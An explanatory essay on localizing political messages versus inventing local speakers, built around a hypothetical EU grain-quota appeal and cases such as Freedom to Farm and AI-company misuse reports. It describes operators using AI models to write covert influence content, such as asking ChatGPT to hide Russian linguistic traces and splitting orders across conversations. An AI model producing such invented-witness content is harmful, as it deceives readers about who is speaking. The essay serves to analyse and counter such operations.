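# One Political Message in Many Languages Under Invented Local Identities: Influence Operation or Localization?

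## What is the difference between localizing a message and inventing local speakers for it?

A campaign seeking support in several countries has to translate its message and usually adapt it too. It may need to convert prices into the local currency, replace jokes that foreign readers wouldn't understand, and refer to laws by their local names. Charities, parties, trade associations and governments routinely do this, mostly under their own names. Some organisations instead invent a resident of each country, present the message as that resident's own view, and hide their role in it. The Russian operation Doppelganger and the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage both used false identities to address foreign audiences.

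Localizing a message and inventing local speakers for it can look much alike to the writer. This similarity matters more now that an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude often does the writing. A client can ask for five national versions of one appeal in a single request, and the honest and covert versions may differ only in the few words that identify the speaker.

### The grain-quota appeal

Suppose the European Union plans a quota on grain imports, and a group of food businesses called the Open Grain Alliance opposes it. In a short German appeal, the alliance argues that the quota will make bread and animal feed more expensive and asks readers to write to their member of the European Parliament before the vote. It wants the same appeal in Polish, French, Italian and Romanian, and could order the set in either of two versions.

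| Language | Local detail in both versions | Speaker in version A | Speaker in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | rye bread, prices in euros | Open Grain Alliance | a baker in Kassel |
| Polish | barley for feed, prices in złoty | Open Grain Alliance | a farmer near Lublin who buys feed for his pigs |
| French | soft wheat and baguettes, prices in euros | Open Grain Alliance | a school cook in Limoges |
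| Italian | durum wheat and pasta, prices in euros | Open Grain Alliance | a pasta maker near Foggia |
| Romanian | maize, prices in lei | Open Grain Alliance | a pensioner in Iași |

Translated into English, the German text of version A reads, "The quota would add 20 cents to a loaf of rye bread," with the alliance's name underneath. Version B reads, "I have baked rye bread in Kassel for nineteen years, and the quota would add 20 cents to every loaf I sell." The price, the argument and the request to write to Parliament are the same. But the baker and the other four residents do not exist, and the alliance's name appears nowhere in version B.

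### Translating, adapting, assigning a speaker

An order for version B bundles three tasks that a client could also order separately.

A translator replaces the German words with Polish words that mean the same thing. The "we" in the German appeal stands for the alliance, and so does the Polish *my* ("we"). Scholars of translation disagree about whose purpose the translator serves. Pym quotes the translation theorist Christiane Nord's rule that "the translator must not act contrary to the sender's intention". He finds that it fits badly with her theory, which puts the purpose of whoever commissions the translation first. Neither view has the translator attribute the text to a new author.

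Adapting goes further. W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization*, a short guide from the body that sets standards for the web, describes localization as fitting a product or document to the language, culture and other requirements of a particular market. The changes it lists include date formats, currency, sorting order, colours, legal requirements, and references that people in another culture could misread or find insensitive. In hard cases, localizers may have to rethink a product's logic and design. The list is open-ended, but every item on it concerns the text or the product rather than who is speaking. For political texts, it helps to define localization explicitly as adapting a text to a country's language, idiom, units, law and examples while keeping the same sender, meaning the person or organisation that decides what the message says and has it published. In the grain appeal,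 localizing the text means changing 20 cents to about 85 groszy and replacing the rye loaf with pig feed.

Slogans need more freedom than that. Suppose the German appeal opens with a play on *kleine Brötchen backen*, literally "to bake small rolls", which Germans say of someone who has to make do with less. An Italian writer might start instead from *buono come il pane*, "good as bread", a compliment for a kind person. Rewriting a message this freely in another language, changing almost all the words to try to keep the effect, is called transcreation. Díaz-Millón and Olvera-Lobo (2021), in *Towards a definition of transcreation*, reviewed 64 academic works on it and found no agreed definition; some scholars think it is just another label for translation. Their own definition combines translation, cultural adaptation and creative reworking, in proportions that depend on the client's brief,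 the text and the audience. They place the practice halfway between translation and copywriting, where the idea of a translation error no longer applies. In advertising, the adapted campaign still has to respect the brand's identity. The alliance can put its name to an Italian slogan that shares nothing with the German one, so heavy rewriting for each country is not by itself a sign of concealment.

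Assigning a speaker is a different task, in which the writer decides who the "I" of the text is and supplies a name, a trade and a town. An invented local speaker is a nonexistent person or outlet that the sender presents to the audience as a real local source. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) gives the example of Jenna Abrams, a persona of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll" organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posted under false identities. A website ran a short article about "her" tweet on Kim Kardashian.

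An outlet can also be an invented local speaker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the maker of Claude, traces about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency. The agency signed articles with the names of journalists who did not exist and adjusted the tone for readers in different regions. Adjusting the tone is ordinary localization, which a real newspaper group might also do, but the false bylines invent speakers for the message.

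The third task can change who appears to be talking, but it doesn't have to. The alliance may have a real member who is a baker in Kassel, and may draft a statement for her to correct and sign as a member. Planners also invent people for their own use. An audience persona is a made-up typical reader ("Sabine, 48, runs a bakery") that a team uses to tailor a text and never presents to the public.

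A message can also hide its sender when the speaker is real. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser sends out a directive through an app, an AI model writes a differently worded post for each supporter, and the supporters publish the posts on their own accounts. The paper classifies online campaigns by whether the speaker's identity is real or fake and whether the words come from the speaker or a central office. Grassroots action and cyborg propaganda both have real speakers, but in cyborg propaganda the words are supplied to them. Version B has a fake speaker, but if a real Kassel baker posted the alliance's text as her own spontaneous view, that would be cyborg propaganda. Her audience would be right that she exists but wrong about where the message came from and how independent it was. The paper is conceptual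 and relies on marketing material, leaked documents and press investigations, so it is better evidence that such tools exist than of how much they are used. Its classification is still useful because it separates two defects that the word "fake" can refer to, an invented speaker and supplied words. A request for version B has the plainer defect, since its Kassel speaker does not exist.

### From one invented baker to an influence operation

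An invented speaker in a text, such as the baker, becomes a sockpuppet when somebody opens a profile in that name and posts from it. A sockpuppet is an account that a person runs under a false identity to pass as someone unconnected to them. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) uses the term more broadly. It studied comment sections on nine websites and counted as a sockpuppet any account whose owner had at least one other account. It distinguished "pretenders", which pass for separate people, from accounts whose common owner is plain to other users. Only pretenders fit the narrower definition. In one of the paper's examples, a comment from one account says a blog is possibly the best the writer has ever read, a comment from a second account warmly thanks the first, and an ordinary user tells the pair to stop talking to themselves.

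Astroturfing means making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) define political astroturfing as a campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently of one another. One of their cases is the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the 2012 national elections. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes the harm as a loss of context, because readers can no longer tell who is speaking or why, and what looks like a crowd may be a single actor.

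Version B is a weak example of astroturfing. A reader in Kassel sees only one baker, which doesn't suggest broad support. The message would appear widely supported only to someone who follows the debate in several languages, such as a journalist in Brussels, or if the alliance also invented twenty residents per country. An invented local speaker can therefore deceive readers without astroturfing.

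An influence operation, the widest of these terms, is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated. Nimmo's definition requires that the effort rely at least in part on covert activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly describes covert operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who do not reveal their true identity or intentions. Anthropic's looser wording covers efforts to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence", which "typically" conceal their origin, so it could arguably include an openly signed but badly distorted campaign. None of the three definitions requires that the message be false, and Nimmo uses a separate term, disinformation, for deliberately spreading falsehoods. Even if every figure in version B were correct, the campaign could still be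 an influence operation.

A case from OpenAI shows how localization skills can serve concealment. The company banned a cluster of accounts that very likely originated in Russia and promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. An honest client also wants English that reads as native, but for a different reason, and the reason behind a request is seldom so plain from its wording.

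### How researchers grade the spread of an operation

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published when he was head of investigations at Graphika, a social media analysis firm. Outsiders can seldom establish whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, but they can observe whether its message spread beyond the community where the operators planted it.

| Category | What happens to the message | Nimmo's example |
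|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Polish accounts in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell silent within hours |
| Two | It spreads on one platform only, or sits on several without spreading | Spamouflage as of 2020, whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | It spreads on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream media reported it |
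| Four | Mainstream media carry it | An Iranian false story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

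An operation's category applies at a particular time, and it can rise and later fall. Anthropic put the French agency's news sites in Category Two, and OpenAI put its Russian case at the lower end of Category Three.

The scale measures only how far a message spreads. Nimmo meant it to work for any actor, so a researcher could use it to compare a government's official statements with its covert campaigns. Version A would reach Category Four if newspapers printed it, and version B would stay in Category One or Two if nobody shared it, even though version B is the deceptive one. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that seek virality but is less useful for others. A campaign aimed at a handful of legislators might score low until it succeeded.

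### Who can see what

An AI model works from one request, or at most one conversation. If the request is to turn the appeal into a first-person post by a baker in Kassel, the model has little evidence of whether the baker exists. She may be a real member of the alliance who will read the draft tonight. The text may also be for a novel or for a training course on spotting fake accounts. A client can also order the five languages in five separate conversations, each of which contains only one unremarkable resident with an opinion about grain.

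The company that runs the model can look at an account's whole history and compare accounts with each other. One of the Russian operators in OpenAI's case repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet. Anyone might want such a summary, but the request is stronger evidence of involvement when the same user has also generated the channel's profile picture. Anthropic also says its staff may find an operation while the operators are still building it, whereas a social media company usually finds it once the content is in circulation. This advantage ends at publication, after which Anthropic depends on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting to learn what became of the texts.

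Staff at a social media platform, by contrast, can see the published posts, when they went up and from which internet addresses, but not the instructions behind them. Kumar and colleagues used this kind of data to identify sockpuppets, by looking for accounts that had posted from the same address in the same discussion within fifteen minutes of each other, and had done so in at least three discussions. Schoch and colleagues argue that investigators should look for coordination across groups of accounts, because a single account may show nothing odd. The platform would see version A as five posts with one signature, but version B as posts from five people in five countries with no visible connection. The brief that connects them is in a chat log at another company.

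The model has to decide whether to write the texts before any posts exist, and often before the account has much history, so it has to rely on the wording of the request. What in that wording distinguishes version A from version B, and how reliably?

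## What does an invented local speaker add to a message, and why is that deceptive?

Both versions of the grain appeal make the same claim about the quota and give the same figure. If the figure is right, a reader of version B learns something true about the price of bread, so it isn't obvious what harm the baker does.

The argument that the invented baker is deceptive has three premises. Readers decide how far to believe a message partly by who is speaking. A local person with first-hand experience and no tie to the campaign earns trust that the Open Grain Alliance would not. And the alliance invented the baker to get that trust. If all three hold, version B misleads readers about how much reason they have to believe it, even if all its claims about the quota are true.

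### Why readers look at the speaker

On most policy questions, even sensible readers can't judge the argument and ignore the person making it, because they can't check the claims themselves. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, separates statements that an outsider can check from those that only people in the field can. Anyone in Kassel can find out what a rye loaf costs today, but hardly anyone there can work out whether an import quota will affect mills and wholesalers in a way that adds 20 cents to the price.

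Readers in this position rely on indirect evidence. Goldman lists five kinds that a layperson might use: the arguments each side offers, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past record. Version B corrupts several of these. It presents nineteen years at the oven as a credential, though nobody has that experience, and it hides the alliance's interest. Readers who come across two or three of the invented residents also see agreement that doesn't exist.

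The hidden interest probably matters most. Goldman treats it as common sense that when two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He also notes that a speaker's interests are often among the easier things for a layperson to find out. That is true of version A, where the alliance's name is under the text, but readers of version B have no reason to look for a hidden interest.

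A speaker's direct acquaintance with the subject also counts. In experiments by Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), sources described people they had known for different lengths of time, and reports from more credible sources had more impact. By analogy, a baker who buys flour every week should carry more weight on flour prices than a lobby group in Brussels.

Birnbaum and colleagues varied acquaintance, and the experiments described later vary how many people speak or where their information comes from, but none of them tests whether a German reader believes a speaker more for being German. The claim that being local in itself earns trust is therefore the least tested part of the argument. It is plausible, and the alliance evidently believes it, since it wants a different town for each language. But the argument does not depend on it, because the claimed first-hand experience and the apparent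 absence of a sponsor would still be false.

The false statements in version B are about the baker, not the quota. The alliance could remove them by printing only its own accurate sentences above the signature "Sabine K., baker, Kassel". Readers would still conclude from the signature alone that this woman exists, that she knows the trade, and that nobody with grain to sell asked her to write. The alliance put the signature there to make them believe this.

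### What five voices are worth

Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much several speakers should change a reader's confidence in a claim. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the quota will noticeably raise the price of bread, the odds are 1:4. Each piece of testimony multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, *r*, which is the probability that the speaker would say this if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would say it if the claim were false. If the baker is twice as likely to complain if the quota will raise prices as if it won't, *r* is 2. The odds become 2:4, and the reader should now be 33% confident.

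If *n* speakers are independent, their ratios multiply:

new odds = old odds × *rⁿ*

If all *n* repeat a single voice, the odds go up only once:

new odds = old odds × *r*

Speakers are "independent" here if, once a reader knows whether the claim is true, learning what one speaker said doesn't help the reader predict what another will say.

| Voices heard | Odds if independent | Belief if independent | Belief if all repeat one voice |
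|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:4 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4:4 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 8:4 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 16:4 | 80% | 33% |
| 5 | 32:4 | 89% | 33% |

Goldman shows why the right-hand column stays flat. Let X stand for the first speaker holding that the claim H is true, and Y for the second speaker holding the same. The likelihood ratio of the two together splits into two factors:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

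The first factor measures how much evidence the first speaker provides alone, and the second measures how much the other speaker adds. If the second speaker blindly follows the first, she agrees whether H is true or false, so both of her probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and she adds nothing. The same holds if she goes along with him 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, she must be more likely to agree when the first speaker is right than when he is wrong. For instance, she might have seen the event herself, or she might have listened to his reasons, tried out objections and found that they failed.

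Another philosopher, Barnett, reaches much the same conclusion by asking what one should have expected beforehand. If it is certain in advance that two thinkers, or twenty, will agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one thinker's belief would be alone. Anyone who had read the alliance's order could have predicted all five residents' opinions.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle is certainly open to doubt when the followers are real. People choose whom to follow, and some choose well, so having a thoughtful follower may be a point in someone's favour. But this doubt doesn't help version B. A real baker to whom the alliance sends a draft can read it, compare it with her flour bills and decline to sign. Say she would sign with probability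 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false. Her signature then doubles the odds that the claim is true, even though she didn't write the draft. The invented baker's signature leaves the odds unchanged, because she signs whether or not the claim is true.

The table understates how much version B misleads readers, because it assigns a ratio of 2 to the single underlying voice. That voice is the alliance, which opposes the quota and would say that bread prices will rise almost regardless of whether they will. If it would say so with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.90 when it is false (figures chosen only for illustration), its ratio is about 1.06, and belief goes from 20% to 21%. A reader of version A who knows nothing else and can't check the reasoning should stay at about that level. A reader of version B who believes the baker is real goes to 33%, and someone who meets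 all five residents and believes they are real goes to 89%. Everyone in this example reasons correctly, but version B's readers are misled because they believe the invented speakers are real.

### What people do when one source sounds like several

Experiments suggest that readers are poor at noticing when several voices share one source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments with 240 people each. In the basic design, participants read invented news articles on whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles citing four different experts, plus one unfavourable article. A second group read the same set, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

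The table gives the rise in confidence, in points, over the group that read one article on each side.

| What participants read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, with a question about the sources first | 14 | 11 |
| The Japan articles, counting only people who had just said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
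| News articles on a bear at a high school | 23 | 4 |

The gap between the two columns was not statistically significant in the first four rows. Inattention doesn't explain this, since most participants could pick out the names of the experts they had read. The fourth row is the most striking because those people had stated the right principle minutes before failing to apply it. It is also the weakest statistically, because the comparison includes only about 80 people and could easily miss a real difference of six points. After the researchers excluded the most extreme answers from the third experiment, the results showed that participants partly discounted the repeated source.

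The bear story is the exception. When four articles quoted the one student who claimed to have seen the bear, readers largely treated them as a single report. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can verify by looking. A forecast about bread prices is such a claim, but version B also presents its residents as witnesses, each reporting from their own till, pigsty or kitchen. Readers who are quite good at spotting one witness quoted four times would correctly give more weight to four different witnesses, and an organisation that invents the witnesses exploits that good habit.

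The participants could also see the shared expert's name on the page, formatted to look like a link, so the experiments tested whether people use information they have. Version B withholds that information from its readers, so even a reader who never fell for the illusion would be misled.

In a related study from *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), 177 students read comments about preserving open land from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Each student read either three favourable comments from three men, the same three comments from one man, or a single comment from that man. They then estimated what share of the state's homeowners were in favour. The average estimates were 72% after three speakers, 66% after one man's three comments and 57% after his single comment. Most students correctly remembered how many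 people they had heard from, and the pattern held among those students alone.

Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person repeating himself had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the estimates themselves, which would understate what the extra speakers added. In the open-land study, Jim's repetition raised the estimate 9 percentage points above that for a single comment, and three separate speakers raised it 15, so the two extra people accounted for about 40% of the effect. The students were also estimating only how popular the policy was, and didn't have to judge whether it was a good one or whether Jim stood to gain from promoting it.

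In *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, Lee and Nass (2004) had 40 people listen to five positive reviews of a book, either in five synthetic voices or in one. Those who heard five voices rated the book more highly and expected the public to like it more. Collins (2011) summarises experiments by the psychologists Harkins and Petty from 1981 and 1987 as showing that several sources are particularly influential to the extent that people perceive them as diverse. A baker, a pig farmer, a school cook, a pasta maker and a pensioner are a very diverse group of opponents of a grain quota.

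Several speakers may persuade better than one for reasons unrelated to their apparent independence. Chang, Mukherjee and Chattopadhyay (2023), in *More voices persuade*, propose that a video advertisement persuades better with several narrators because a change of voice catches listeners' attention and helps them take in the message. If they are right, some of the gain doesn't depend on deception, and the alliance could get it openly by hiring five actors to read version A. Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) reach the conclusion in their title, *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, which also fits much of what Yousif and colleagues found. So the invented speakers may add less in practice than the jump from 33% to 89% implies. This lowers the estimate of the harm but doesn't affect the charge of deception, which concerns what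 the alliance led people to believe and why.

### If each reader meets only one speaker

Few people follow the debate in more than one language, which is the main problem for the crowd argument. For everyone else, the calculation has to use *n* = 1. In the illustration above, the sender's gain then shrinks to the difference between 21% and 33%, which comes entirely from an apparent first-hand witness and a missing sponsor. That is much less than 89%, but it applies to every reader in each country, so a campaign in five languages repeats the same kind of deception separately in each one.

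The impression of a crowd returns if somebody reports the voices in other countries. The alliance could tell German journalists that farmers in Poland and school cooks in France are protesting too, and quote its own invented speakers as proof. Another experiment by Weaver and colleagues suggests that readers would find it hard to resist this impression. The researchers had 110 students read a party member's call for a softer line on abortion, either once or in three wordings. When he was an American Republican, repetition didn't change the students' estimates of support within his party, since they already had a fair idea of where Republicans stood. When he belonged to a Belgian party that the researchers had made up, the estimates averaged 43% after one statement and 63% after three. Most Germans know just as little about the mood among farmers near Lublin.

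Readers who know that repeated statements come from one person discount the repetition only briefly. In a further study, students at Princeton, where opinion was against founding professional schools, read one student's argument in favour of them either once or three times. When asked immediately about student opinion in general, they ignored the repetition. When asked after spending about five minutes on an unrelated article, those who had read three statements put support at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for those who had read one. Apparently the opinion still felt familiar after they had forgotten where it came from. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss a similar finding by earlier researchers, the "sleeper effect", in which some shifts of opinion towards a communicator's position are larger after a lapse of time than immediately after the message. If a newspaper reveals a month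 later that the baker was invented, the report may not undo all her influence on readers.

### There must be a baker who agrees

A defender of version B might say that the baker is invented but representative. Kassel has plenty of bakers, flour is a large part of their costs, and some of them surely dislike the quota. On this view, the alliance has only invented a speaker for an opinion that real bakers hold.

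If so, the alliance could find one and ask her. The search would also be a test, since the first baker might say yes, or the first twelve might say that their flour is local and the quota doesn't concern them. A real signature is evidence because the baker could have refused to give it. By inventing the speaker, the alliance gets the signature whatever the bakers of Kassel think, and avoids learning that they disagree.

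If the alliance knows that many bakers agree, it can say so in its own name: "Of the 60 bakers we asked, 41 expect to raise prices." A journalist can challenge that claim by asking for the survey. If a journalist asks to speak to Sabine K., the alliance can only ignore the request or make up something else.

### Pseudonyms, ghostwriters and novelists

Plenty of respectable writing conceals or supplies an identity, and a rule that condemned all of it would be a bad rule.

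Dissidents use false names because their real ones could put them in prison. Suppose a nurse describes conditions in a state hospital and signs as "Olga". The name is false, but she is a real nurse who works in that hospital and decided to speak, so her testimony is almost as strong as it would be under her real name. It is somewhat weaker because nobody can check her record or hold her to account, but readers can see that a lone first name may well be a pseudonym and allow for that. She may even change her town and age for safety, as long as she doesn't change the details that give her account weight. Safety doesn't justify signing as five different nurses, because the four extra names don't protect her.

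A harder case is an exiled opposition group that writes as an invented resident because no real resident dares to. The danger is real, and it is a reason to hide the members' names. But the group could do that by signing as "a group of exiles who cannot give their names," without pretending to have a local witness. Some people will still think the danger excuses the deception.

The audience for a ghostwritten speech may be wrong about who chose the words, but it is right that the minister endorses them. The minister read the draft, could have struck out any line, and will have to defend the speech afterwards. A real baker who approves the alliance's text and signs as a member is in the same position. Even in cyborg propaganda, where she would pass the text off as her own idea, her agreement may carry some weight because she could have declined.

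Inventing a speaker isn't deceptive when readers know they are reading fiction. A novelist can give a Kassel baker a long monologue against the European Union, and no reader will take it as a report from Kassel. The monologue may still move people, perhaps more than any statistic could. The same monologue would be version B if it were printed as a letter to the editor, because it would then offer readers false testimony.

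| Practice | Does the speaker exist? | Could the speaker have refused? | What the audience gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | Yes | Yes | The speaker's name |
| Ghostwritten speech | Yes | Yes | At most, who chose the words |
| Cyborg propaganda | Yes | Yes | Who started the message and how independent the speaker is |
| Recognisable fiction | No | No | Nothing |
| Invented local speaker | No | No | Whether any witness exists, and who is asking for support |

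The best way to sort these cases is to ask whether readers would give the message less weight if they learned how it came about. Whether the speaker exists is a weaker test, because fiction isn't deceptive in this way even though its speaker is invented, and cyborg propaganda deceives even with a real one. Olga's readers would give her message about the same weight if they learned her real name, and the novelist's readers already know the speaker is invented. If the readers in Kassel learned that a trade group with a stake in the vote was speaking as the woman with nineteen years of experience, the point about the price of a loaf would lose most of the weight she had added. The alliance could still use the character if it presented her as fictional and put its own name underneath, as charities and companies sometimes do with theirs.

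## How do charities, parties and companies localize a political message?

Organisations that campaign openly in many countries may change almost everything about a text except who is behind it. They hire local writers, swap the examples, have local people front the campaign and sometimes use fictional characters. This is honest as long as the audience can find out who is behind the message, and anyone presented as a real supporter exists and has agreed to speak. Some corporate campaigns have failed to meet one or both conditions. The largest of these described below faked the support of real people without asking them.

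### From the source text to the published versions

*Access and Inclusion* (2021), which investigators at the human rights organisation Amnesty International wrote with its translation department, advises bringing in a translator while a project is still being planned, because money and time are often short by the end. In its design guidance, Amnesty warns designers that a Spanish text typically runs 20% longer than the English and that Arabic needs the whole layout reversed, though nobody may flip an editorial photograph to suit the new layout.

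The translator then needs a brief. At Amnesty, the brief includes notes on context and a PDF showing where each line will appear on the page. For a political appeal, it would also list what has to stay the same. The Open Grain Alliance might tell its Polish writer to keep the argument about costs and the request to write to Parliament, but to drop the rye loaf and the pun on small rolls.

Translators receive a glossary with the brief so that they translate terms consistently. Amnesty keeps a database of more than 22,000 human rights terms in 10 languages. Its translators also use a "translation memory", software that stores past translations of sentences for reuse. A style guide covers tone, such as whether to call German readers *du* or *Sie*. Amnesty recommends keeping all the versions in one spreadsheet, with a column for each language, because a correction made in one of several separate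 files might never reach the others.

The organisation then translates and adapts the message, and checks the result. Amnesty's guide gives the example of *zenana*, an Arabic word for buzzing that some speakers use for a drone, which Google Translate rendered as "dungeon". Today's AI models may well translate the word correctly, but an organisation still needs someone who would notice if they didn't. In 2016 Amnesty's head of translation, Lucio Bagnulo, told Slator, a translation industry news site, that a human translator should always do the final pass over a machine-translated document. He added that mishandled human rights terms could have legal consequences.

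Organisations check translations in different ways. At Global Voices, where volunteers translate news stories, a manager for each language site has to review every translation before it appears. Farm Radio International, a Canadian charity that supplies scripts to radio stations, suggests a check that works even if the editor can't read the new language. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the text back into the original language, and the editor compares the result with the original.

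Global Voices publishes the translator's name and picture beside the author's, at the same size. Every story links to all its other language versions, so a reader of the Polish text can see that a German one exists.

Whoever ran version B of the grain appeal could follow all of these steps except the last, so a professional brief is poor evidence of honesty. A hasty brief is not evidence of deceit either, because a charity with two volunteers may have no glossary, no style guide and nobody in Romania to check the result.

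### Campaigns that sign their own names

In 2021 Amnesty translated the main findings of a report on repression in Xinjiang into 12 languages, including Uyghur, Kazakh and Turkish. Amnesty and local partners distributed the translations in countries where many of the interviewees and interpreters lived. According to Slator, Amnesty's language centre handled 55 languages in 2015 with a dozen staff translators and many freelancers, while many national sections ran their own translation and made their own decisions about it.

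Avaaz, an online petition organisation, works from the centre instead. It describes itself as a single global team without national chapters, whose members set its priorities in polls. Its job advert *Language Associate* explains how campaign emails get from English into 17 languages. Avaaz wants "writers, not just translators", and the person it hires will adapt the emails for Mandarin speakers in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Malaysia. They will report to an Avaaz campaigner and can live in a European time zone. So a freelancer in Lisbon might write to people in Taipei, in their own idiom and with their own politics in mind, on instructions from an English-speaking office. A covert campaign could also work this way, but Avaaz sends its emails under its own name, and the members who Avaaz says sign its petitions and email governments do so for themselves.

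The European Union has an official procedure for multi-country campaigns, the European Citizens' Initiative, in which a million citizens can ask the European Commission to propose a law. *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires an initiative to have at least seven organisers who live in seven different member states. They have to prove where they live, the Commission publishes their names, and national law must provide penalties for false declarations. A contributor to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum explains that organisers can submit the text in any of the 24 official languages. Once the Commission has registered the initiative, it translates the text into all the others. The organisers may translate supporting documents themselves, but the translations have to match what they submitted, so they have much less freedom than Avaaz's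 writers.

Opponents of the grain quota could legitimately commission a text in 24 languages, backed by seven named residents of seven countries. Using several local spokespeople for one message is therefore not a sign of deception if anyone can look them up.

Volt, a party that campaigns across Europe, repeats itself even more. Volt Europa's *Future. Made In Europe* says the party is standing in the European elections in 15 countries "on one programme". That programme, Volt Europa's *Future* (2023), sets a goal of 23 seats in the European Parliament. Volt Österreich's *What does Volt stand for?* and the edition from Volt Luxembourg repeat whole paragraphs of it in English, including the 23-seat goal. Software that looks for copied text would correctly flag these pages as coordinated, and the party presents that coordination as a reason to vote for it.

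### One company campaign under seven names

In 2017 the EU was deciding whether to renew its approval of glyphosate, a key ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Unearthed's *How lobbyists for Monsanto led a ‘grassroots farmers’ movement* (2018) reports that Monsanto paid Red Flag, a Dublin consultancy, up to €200,000 to set up a farmers' campaign against a ban. Red Flag called the campaign "freedom to farm", but presented it to farmers as Free to Farm in Britain, Agriculture et Liberté ("farming and freedom") in France and Raum für Landwirtschaft ("room for farming") in Germany. Unearthed found seven such groups, many of them registered to Red Flag's Dublin address and to the email account of an employee of Lincoln Strategy, an American consultancy. At agricultural shows, staff on the groups' stands handed out material on glyphosate and collected signatures.

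Using a different name in each language is ordinary transcreation, and Monsanto could have put its own name alongside all seven. But the Twitter profile of the French group, Agriculture et Liberté, described it as "a group of French farmers who have come together". A note at the bottom of the group's website acknowledged industry support, but the Twitter account and the press coverage did not mention it. The group's representative quoted in one newspaper was Lincoln Strategy's director for northern Europe.

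Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which opposed glyphosate, so its account needs some corroboration. Monsanto confirmed that it had supported the project, along with other makers and users of such products, and said thousands of farmers had backed it. The Independent, which investigated at the same time, also found that Red Flag ran the campaign with Lincoln Strategy's help. According to a document cited by Friends of the Earth (2022), another environmental group, the PR firm FleishmanHillard was also buying web addresses and building sites on the same theme. Red Flag's chief executive, Karl Brophy, denied any attempt to hide the firms' involvement. He said farmers had spoken "in their own voices" and that he did not recognise some of the groups.

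Both sides can be largely right. The farmers who signed existed and could have walked past the stand, and many of them must have wanted to keep using glyphosate. Their signatures are evidence of what some farmers thought. But the association described in the Twitter profile, founded by French farmers on their own initiative, did not exist. In that respect the group was an invented local speaker with real supporters. Most readers would have given its statements less weight if the profile had included one more line saying that a consultancy had set up the group with a manufacturer's money.

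| Campaign | Reach | Who adapts the text | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty's Xinjiang findings | 12 languages | Amnesty's translators | Amnesty |
| Avaaz emails | 17 languages | Writers who report to an Avaaz campaigner | Avaaz, with members signing petitions themselves |
| European Citizens' Initiatives | 24 languages | The Commission, and the organisers for supporting documents | At least seven organisers from seven countries |
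| Volt's election programme | 15 countries | Volt's central and national organisations | Volt |
| Freedom to Farm | At least 7 countries | Red Flag and Lincoln Strategy | A separate "farmers' group" in each country |

A campaign like Freedom to Farm needs little writing for each country, just a name, a slogan and a few lines of "about us" text. An AI model could produce all of it in a minute without inventing a person, so a check only for made-up people would miss it.

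### Practices that resemble invented speakers

Several ordinary practices use a partly or wholly invented person, or words that someone else wrote. The table describes how each works when an organisation does it properly.

| Practice | Is there a real person behind the words? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Audience persona | No, but the persona doesn't speak | Nothing, because the public never sees it |
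| Template letter | Yes, the supporter who signs | The supporter's name, and sometimes the organiser's |
| Quote drafted for a spokesperson | Yes, the person who approves it | The speaker's name and position, but seldom who drafted the words |
| Renamed witness | Yes | That the name is not the real one |
| Composite witness | Several people, none of whom said all of it | That the character combines several people |
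| Actor or mascot | Only the sponsor | That this is an advertisement, and whose |
| Localized drama | Only the producers | That the story is fiction |

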